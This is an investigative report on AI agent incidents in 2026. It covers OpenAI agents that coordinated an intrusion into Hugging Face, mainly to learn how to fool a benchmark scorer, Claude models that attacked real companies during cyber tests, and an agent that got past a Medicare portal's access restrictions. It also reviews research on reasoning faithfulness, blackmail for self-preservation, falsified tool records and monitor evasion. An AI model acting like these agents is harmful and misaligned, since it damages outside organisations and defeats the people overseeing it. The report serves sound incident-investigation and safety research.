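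The second row has the weakest support. When 38148c found the credentials, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to report to "MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer from this that MARB051 had assigned the search, but they added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not go back to look for the assignment. Even if they are right, MARB051 may have had the idea independently of PHASEONE10841's request. OpenAI reports that agents were already asking for evaluation material from Hugging Face on 8 July. Those requests were for public material, which would not normally require stolen credentials, but they show that interest in Hugging Face had more than one source.

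The evidence for MARB051's change of plan is better. In its reasoning, the agent mentions the confirmed result, judges it more important than its current project, and then decides to switch.

The two reports agree closely on times. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first file access at about 04:40 on 11 July, while OpenAI gives 09:41 and 04:38. Both reports rely on OpenAI's data, and OpenAI drew on the outside researchers' work, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The researchers count two working credentials found by 38148c, but OpenAI counts 14, and neither report explains the difference.

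A message that stopped an action is unusually clear evidence of influence. One agent found that it could send email from the hacked Modal sandbox and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving up access or information). The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and decided not to send the email. It had made its action depend on the reply, so the veto was probably decisive, although the agent already had doubts and might have dropped the idea anyway.

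### The arrival of hundreds of agents

Before 38148c's method worked, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort against Hugging Face. Afterwards the share rose to more than 90 percent, and about 700 agents joined in total. At about 16:00 on 11 July, an agent called JAN183411 made a Hugging Face server run its commands. It then became one of the attack's coordinators and assigned other agents to different parts of it.

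The timing strongly suggests that the successful method attracted agents, but it doesn't show which message persuaded each one. The researchers had AI systems analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 appeared to have joined even partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

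For an agent like this, hundreds of messages were probably duplicate causes, so an investigator would have to remove all of them at once to test the other agents' influence.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but do not know which one. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

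### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much this set left out, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and looked for each message's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find an author for only three of these.

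Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample. It started with 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of those to the transcripts. After allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity. At that stage, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

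OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. These came from a simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July, on either of the two models, that mentioned the main board's address and the prefix agents used for messages. The researchers repeated their test on the combined set with 100 new messages:

| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Exact action found | 93 |
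| Likely author found, but not the exact action | 6 |
| No author found | 1 |

In three cases, the message was posted after the author's transcript ended, which suggests that the transcript had lost its final part. The researchers conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of it. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because with one untraced message in 100, the true share of untraced messages could still be about 5 percent.

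The test could also miss an agent that coordinated only through another channel. The test started from messages on the main board, and most of the transcripts were in the set because they mentioned that board. Agents also sent messages through other parts of Artifactory and passed files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated for the researchers that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The researchers' own scans suggest that the other channels carried only a small minority of the communication, but those scans used the same transcripts and so could have missed the same agents.

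### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The researchers therefore looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. They estimated the times in between by counting steps:

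estimated time = t₁ + (k ÷ n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from the first known time to the action. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, 40 steps later, 10:20. The formula would put the tenth of those steps at 10:05. If one of the first ten steps had taken 15 minutes, that estimate would be at least 10 minutes too early.

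Wijk and colleagues tested their time estimates by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the typical error, because known times tend to occur close together, so most hidden times had other known times nearby. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the researchers' estimates for these were within a few minutes.

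An investigator can use such times to place an agent's action in the right part of the morning. The times are too uncertain to show which of two agents had an idea first if the two acted only a minute apart.

### What container resets removed

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and lost its memory of everything since. That period also disappeared from its transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board.

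Two of the 100 messages in the final test came from a period that a reset had erased. One agent sent both. It later found messages under its own name and wrote that it did not remember sending them. Without the board, an investigator might never have noticed that the period was missing.

The researchers estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. Another calculation gave 7.5 percent, which the researchers considered too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers cannot check the adjustment. The average may also understate the loss at the most important time, because two of the largest waves of resets came late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around the hours when 38148c was developing its method for reading Hugging Face's files.

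### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the benchmark's solutions. The transcripts point mainly to a different purpose, which was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. For the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI analysts recorded these reasons, often several for one agent:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
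|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose a main motive for each agent, they judged that about 60 percent mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 percent wanted solutions or records of other attempts. This fits the agents' situation, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They had little reason to expect a legitimate solution, but information about the scorer might still have helped them pass.

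OpenAI's account is closer to Hugging Face's. It says agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. It also reports that agents tried to deceive the scorer, but does not present this as the reason for the intrusion.

The two explanations overlap because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues accept that their categories are often ambiguous, and they didn't have time to check the labels in detail. The 100 agents also joined hours after the first file access, so their motives may differ from those of the agents that started the attack. JAN183411, for example, hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its exact task.

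If the agents' written reasoning reflects why they acted, the evidence suggests that they had a mixture of motives, and that the most common one among agents that joined at the peak was to learn how the scorer worked. Better protection for the solutions would not have removed that motive.

### Causes that began before July

OpenAI also examined its training records and found similar behaviour two months before the July transcripts, which on their own make the board look new. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI also found that agents' sharing of unauthorised information with each other became more serious during one of the training runs behind the research model.

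On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of Artifactory, and it told the outside researchers that the switch had erased the old messages. PHASEONE10841 therefore had no old board to copy. But OpenAI reports that the research model's training overlapped with the period when the old board existed, and training may have made the model more likely to create another. Context attribution on PHASEONE10841's transcript could not detect that influence, because it would be in the model's weights and not in any passage the agent read.

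People also missed a chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the old copy offline after an outage in early July, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment that resembles a but-for test of the agents' set-up. It measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from one of OpenAI's released products, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its level in the research set-up. This suggests that the bare research set-up was an important enabling condition. OpenAI describes the experiment as preliminary and does not say how many runs it did or which model it tested.

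### AI analysts and their errors

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers read selected messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but often had to accept the AI analysts' findings.

Those analysts made serious errors. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the analysts searched for agents that had considered warning a human, they returned ten examples, but only three to six were genuine.

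They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The first analyst did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

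GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, so the analysts may have been biased towards the agents or even deliberately misled the researchers. The researchers saw no specific case of lying but were not confident they would have detected one. A different model would have been a useful check, especially on the agents' motives, which are open to interpretation. Findings about which agent wrote a message are less vulnerable, because a person can compare the exact text in both places.

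### Falsified records and the need for outside checks

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified tool records, although every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Neither report reconciles the two findings, so an investigator should not assume that a transcript is accurate just because the operator's system produced it.

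The board may not be fully reliable either. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by 13 July and had broken further into the machines running it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way but could not rule it out.

Investigators therefore need to check important actions against another party's records. If a transcript shows an agent uploading a dataset at 04:35 on 11 July, Hugging Face's logs should show the same upload from the same account. Agents had also broken into Hugging Face, so its logs may have been altered too, but an agent would have had to alter both companies' records consistently to hide the upload.

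## Incidents found by searching old records: Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion while it was still under way. In two other cases, the operators discovered the harm weeks or months later by searching their stored records.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic, which develops Claude, began searching its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company was looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached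 had not detected anything.

In each test, the agent had to retrieve a flag from another machine in a fictional scenario. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the environments. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September:

| Model | How it came to a real target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded credentials and user data; deleted records | The company's server stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
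| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a package missing from PyPI, the public registry of Python software | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems, then used one security company's leaked credentials | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's systems nearby on the network | It recognised a real company and stopped |
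| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |

### Instructions, configuration and the model's choices

Anthropic told every agent in its prompts that it had no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to exploit a flaw to reach the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

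The open connection passes the but-for test. In a second post, published on 9 September, Anthropic says it believes the incidents would not have occurred in an isolated environment. But the connection was an enabling condition, so investigators still had to explain why the agents attacked the systems they found.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It based this largely on the agents' reasoning, in which they often described real systems as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were reckless about possible harm.

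The revised account rests partly on reruns from chosen points in the transcripts, in which Anthropic changed what the agents had read:

| Model | Change to the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | The agent wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often, in roughly 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
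| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It accessed the company's site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm prohibition from the operator | 0% |
| Research model | Offered a way to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its target |

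These results suggest different causes for different incidents. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission made a difference, so the missing limits in its prompt were probably an important cause of that attack. For the research model, the lack of a way out mattered more. The Opus 4.6 incident fits the same pattern. That agent tried to abort the task but failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

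Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. Hints that the system was real changed what it wrote but had little effect on what it did, so the false statement in its prompt cannot fully explain its actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require a faulty configuration.

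When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the agent stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the agent continued partly because it had already begun the attack. The reruns started mid-attack, so they do not show how well the same limit would have worked in the original prompt, before the agent had done anything wrong.

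The reruns also made the one encouraging outcome less reassuring. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted that model at the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded an unusual outcome.

Anthropic also looked for causes in training and found no single root cause. In one experiment, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while the ordinary models never did. This shows that flawed training can produce such attacks, but it does not establish that flawed training caused Mythos 5's, especially since Mythos 5 was one of the models that never attacked in the simulation.

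### What the first search missed

The January incident was not among the 141,006 runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

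A search of this kind can fail at any of three points:

P(finding an incident) = P(its run is in the set) × P(the first stage flags it) × P(the reviewer recognises it)

The July search missed the fourth incident at the first point. The September search covered far more runs, but its first stage could have missed an agent that did harm without leaving any sign of internet access, for example by damaging a system inside the company.

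Finding all four known incidents is useful but weak evidence that the search works. A search with only a 47 percent chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The four were also similar, since all took place in Irregular's environments, so they are little help in judging how well the search would find other kinds of harm.

The reviewer can be misled as well. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model to look for sabotage and reckless conduct, on the transcripts of the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50 percent. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that agent had written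 about the harm it caused. An investigator should therefore run the monitor on transcripts both with and without the reasoning, and examine anything it flags in either version.

Investigators can find the right run and still give an incomplete account of it. Anthropic's July post described how Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, but did not mention any deletions. The September post reported that the agent had deleted a user account and other records. The affected company needed to know about the deletions promptly because it might have had to restore the data from a backup.

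Until July, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a review samples 5 percent of runs, it has a 95 percent chance of missing an incident that occurred in only one run, however obvious the incident would be to someone who read the transcript.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. It visited an Australian website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

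OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company had begun a broader review of its agents' activity that month, partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, OpenAI notified Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident and a forensic investigation later that month.

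The two sides would normally hold different parts of the evidence:

| Question | OpenAI | The government |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's task? | The prompt | No direct record |
| How did it get past the restrictions? | Its tool calls and their results | Server logs, if they survive |
| What did it open? | The text it received | Logs of the files the server sent |
| What did it leave behind? | The calls that wrote the files | The files themselves |

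Albanese's description of the incident does not show whether the portal's own logs recorded it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'". The portal could have logged those refusals, but OpenAI's transcript would normally contain them too. Albanese's account could have come from either source, because OpenAI was giving the affected organisations technical information, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The dates suggest that nobody at the portal had raised an alarm in June, since the Signals Directorate heard from Services Australia only after OpenAI's email.

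There is better evidence about what the agent did not obtain. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records, and described the information it accessed as aggregate statistics and internal file names. That finding depends on OpenAI's records being complete, but the portal does not hold individual patients' data, which is a stronger reason to accept it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also said the Medicare system itself was not compromised, so the SBS News headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) is broader than the evidence supports.

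OpenAI's review also identified activity on other Australian sites. Albanese named three organisations whose websites the agents may have used, but Marles said those interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. A search for suspicious activity can raise false alarms as well as miss incidents, and a website's owner often knows better than investigators which pages were public.

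The cause is much less clear than in Anthropic's case. The refused requests show what the agent was trying to get past, but not why it continued. Investigators would need the prompt to see whether OpenAI had limited how the agent could obtain information. If the transcript and a working copy of the portal survive, investigators could also test whether an instruction to respect access restrictions would have stopped the agent at the first refusal. TechRadar reported in September that the technical method was still not public.

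### How late notice destroys evidence

Services Australia heard about the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, and attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it had identified in July, but the earliest incident in that group dated from April, so notice of it came at least 88 days after the event. For the January incident, the delay was at least six months.

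Old entries may have expired by then. The retention periods below are invented, but the dates are those of the Medicare incident:

| If the portal keeps its logs for | The entries from 18 June expire on | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18 July | OpenAI had not yet found the access |
| 60 days | 17 August | OpenAI had known for six days but had not told the government |
| 90 days | 16 September | Services Australia had known for six days, and the Signals Directorate for one |

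If the logs were kept for 60 days, a warning on the day of discovery would have saved them, but the email of 10 September came too late. If they were kept for 90 days, somebody at Services Australia would have had to act on the email within six days to save them, which was less likely because it went to a general mailbox.

An operator can send such a warning before it finishes its investigation. It can give the time, the network addresses involved and the account used, if any, and ask the other party to preserve its logs while both sides check what happened. An early warning may be mistaken, but saving some logs unnecessarily does much less harm than losing the only independent record of a break-in.

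If those logs are gone, the affected party has to rely on the operator's report of what its own agent did, but it can check some of that report against traces that last longer. The files the agent wrote to the internal server may still be there, and investigators can compare their dates and contents with OpenAI's transcript. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent found accounts in the company's database with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Backups could help the company work out when those accounts appeared and which records the agent deleted.

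Repairs can also destroy these traces. The Australian government plans to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected site because the old system is out of date. The move should make another break-in harder, but transferring the published statistics would leave behind the old server's logs and any files the agent had written. Investigators therefore need a complete copy of the server before anyone shuts it down.

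## Whether reasoning written before an action states its cause

Anthropic's first account of its incidents relied on what the agents had written before they acted, and the company later withdrew part of that account. Investigators are still tempted to use a reasoning trace as evidence, because it may be the only record that contains the agent's reason for an action.

The reasoning an agent writes before an action may name the passage that caused the action. It may also be a cause itself, because it is in the model's context when the model writes the tool call. Researchers test the first possibility by planting a known cause and the second by changing the reasoning.

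### The hint experiment

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. They now know a likely cause of the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it. A hint experiment repeats this many times:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
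3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning traces in these cases acknowledge the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched cases with the hint acknowledged ÷ all switched cases

Like the hidden instruction in the GitLab issue, the hint is a passage in the context that changes what the model does. The first three steps are a simple but-for test, so the rate estimates how often a reasoning trace mentions such a passage when it was a cause.

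Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so in under 2 percent of cases.

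Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models and found higher rates of acknowledging the hints, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost double the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that the difference arose because the new hints were more explicit, the scoring accepted broader acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model.

The scoring method made a large difference within Young's own results too. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace with telltale words, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models:

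| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

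The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge found that they relied on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. An investigator who searches a trace for words from a suspect passage will also find mentions that are not reasons for acting.

Young asked each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. If so, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the true acknowledgment rates are somewhat higher.

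Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. A short text cannot contain everything that happened in a model's computation, so the trace may be incomplete without being false. Other tests cleared many of the traces that the hint experiment had flagged, including more than half in some models. An incomplete trace may still be right about the steps it contains. But whether the trace is false or merely incomplete, an investigator would not find the GitLab instruction in it.

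If a provider withholds the reasoning, investigators lose most of the acknowledgements a model makes. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Hint experiments usually put the cue in the user's message, while an injected instruction normally reaches an agent in a tool result. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. These signs were worded identically whether they appeared in the user's message or a tool result.

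The researchers then looked at answers that followed the user's views and counted how often the reasoning contained a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than a mention. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also met it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they read a summary.

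Telling models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The difference between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

These cues were preferences, and models may not mention adapting to a user because it is so ordinary. They might mention a hostile instruction more often. The researchers also wrote the tool call, so the models had not chosen to look for the information. The experiment did not measure how often models acknowledge real attacks, but it suggests that rates measured with cues in the user's message may overestimate how often models acknowledge injected passages.

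### Hard tasks leave more evidence

When a clue is just a professor's answer, a model can copy it without working anything out. In 2025 METR studied clues that take more effort to use, giving models questions that they could not answer without the clues. When a model had to reason to use a clue, its reasoning trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used the clue.

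METR's standard is weaker than one requiring explicit acknowledgement, but it suits an investigation. If the trace shows the model decoding a passage and applying the result, the investigator can see that the model used the passage, even if it never wrote "because of this passage".

If the written reasoning doesn't mention a suspected cause, the significance of that omission therefore depends on the action. The GitLab instruction is a plain request for a token, which an agent could obey with almost no reasoning, so an investigator should expect little written evidence. Breaking into Hugging Face took planning over many steps, and a purpose that shaped those plans would have been much harder to leave out of every trace.

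### Removing a sentence and resampling

The hint experiment does not show whether the reasoning affected the outcome. A model might select an action first and then write a justification that has no effect on it. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning and observing whether the outcome changes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this one sentence at a time, using 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, so the model could write something else. They then compared the final answers, ignoring restarts in which the model wrote a similar sentence again.

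For a harmful action that either happens or does not, investigators can test a sentence of the reasoning the way they test a passage in the but-for test, by calculating the difference between two rates.

Here is an invented example. Before creating the token, the GitLab agent wrote two sentences, and investigators test each with 100 continuations of both kinds:

| Sentence | Token created, sentence kept | Token created, restarted before it | Token created, idea never returned |
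|---|---|---|---|
| "The issue asks for a token, so creating one is part of my task." | 80 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 3 of 30 |
| "The user will be pleased if I finish everything." | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 70 of 90 |

For the first sentence, a simple comparison gives an effect of 80 − 59, or 21 percentage points. But in 70 of the 100 restarts, the agent returned to the same idea, and 56 of those runs ended with a token. Counting only the 30 restarts in which the idea never returned lowers the rate to 10 percent and raises the effect to 70 points. The sentence clearly mattered, but this figure may be too high, because whatever led the agent away from the idea in those 30 runs may also have discouraged it from creating a token.

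The second sentence states a motive, but the action is almost as common without that sentence. The difference is about 2 points, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −9 to 14. An investigator who had read only the trace might have reported that the agent stole the token to please the user.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a test in which a model can blackmail a person to protect itself, and collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences took one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, even though they looked like the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. In earlier work, Bogdan and colleagues similarly found that planning and changes of course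 affected the final answer more than individual calculations did.

An investigator who replaces a sentence in a model's reasoning to test its influence should let the model write the replacement. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases ending the blackmail altogether. A test with only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly suggest that the reasoning had no influence.

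Resampling can also detect a cause that doesn't appear in the trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, then gave its opening sentences to the same model without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose without a sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted traces.

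An instruction can therefore influence an action through reasoning that doesn't mention it, so a but-for test has to restart the run from a point before that reasoning began, as with a written plan.

### Agents acting on their own reasoning

Mathematics questions and blackmail scenarios differ from an agent's work over many steps. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, then swapped the agent's written reasoning between the two histories in each pair.

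Neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file when using its own reasoning. Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, although its context still contained the correct information. The same reasoning led to a move in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved almost identically in this test. In a harder version, where the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

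These results support using the trace as evidence of the immediate cause. An agent may act on a mistaken conclusion even when the correct fact is elsewhere in its context, and an investigator with only the context could not explain the mistake. But the agent seemed to follow the trace's overall conclusion or plan more than its individual statements. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair.

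An agent's stated reasons may not support its decision, even when it acts on that decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation carried out their stated decisions but drew conclusions their reasoning did not support. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action varied tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text. An investigator should therefore quote the sentence that states the decision, so that others can check the interpretation.

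An agent may also write down a good reason not to act and then act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tracks cases in which an agent's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk before it makes a forbidden tool call. Such a warning is evidence that the danger came up in the agent's reasoning, but it does not explain why the agent went ahead.

### GPT-6 Astra and shorter reasoning

Monitorability is how well a second model can work out what an agent did, and what influenced it, from records such as the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

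OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the relevant evidence and are more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappears when OpenAI compares longer traces. In one set of health questions, however, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers, and even the longer traces gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the cue more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so investigators should check the final message as well as the reasoning.

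Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Astra complied in 60.9 percent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

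Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to, though in some cases it tried just because it was aware of being monitored. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, which is consistent with METR's finding. Concealment is a greater risk for actions simple enough to need no written reasoning, which could include obeying a plain injected instruction.

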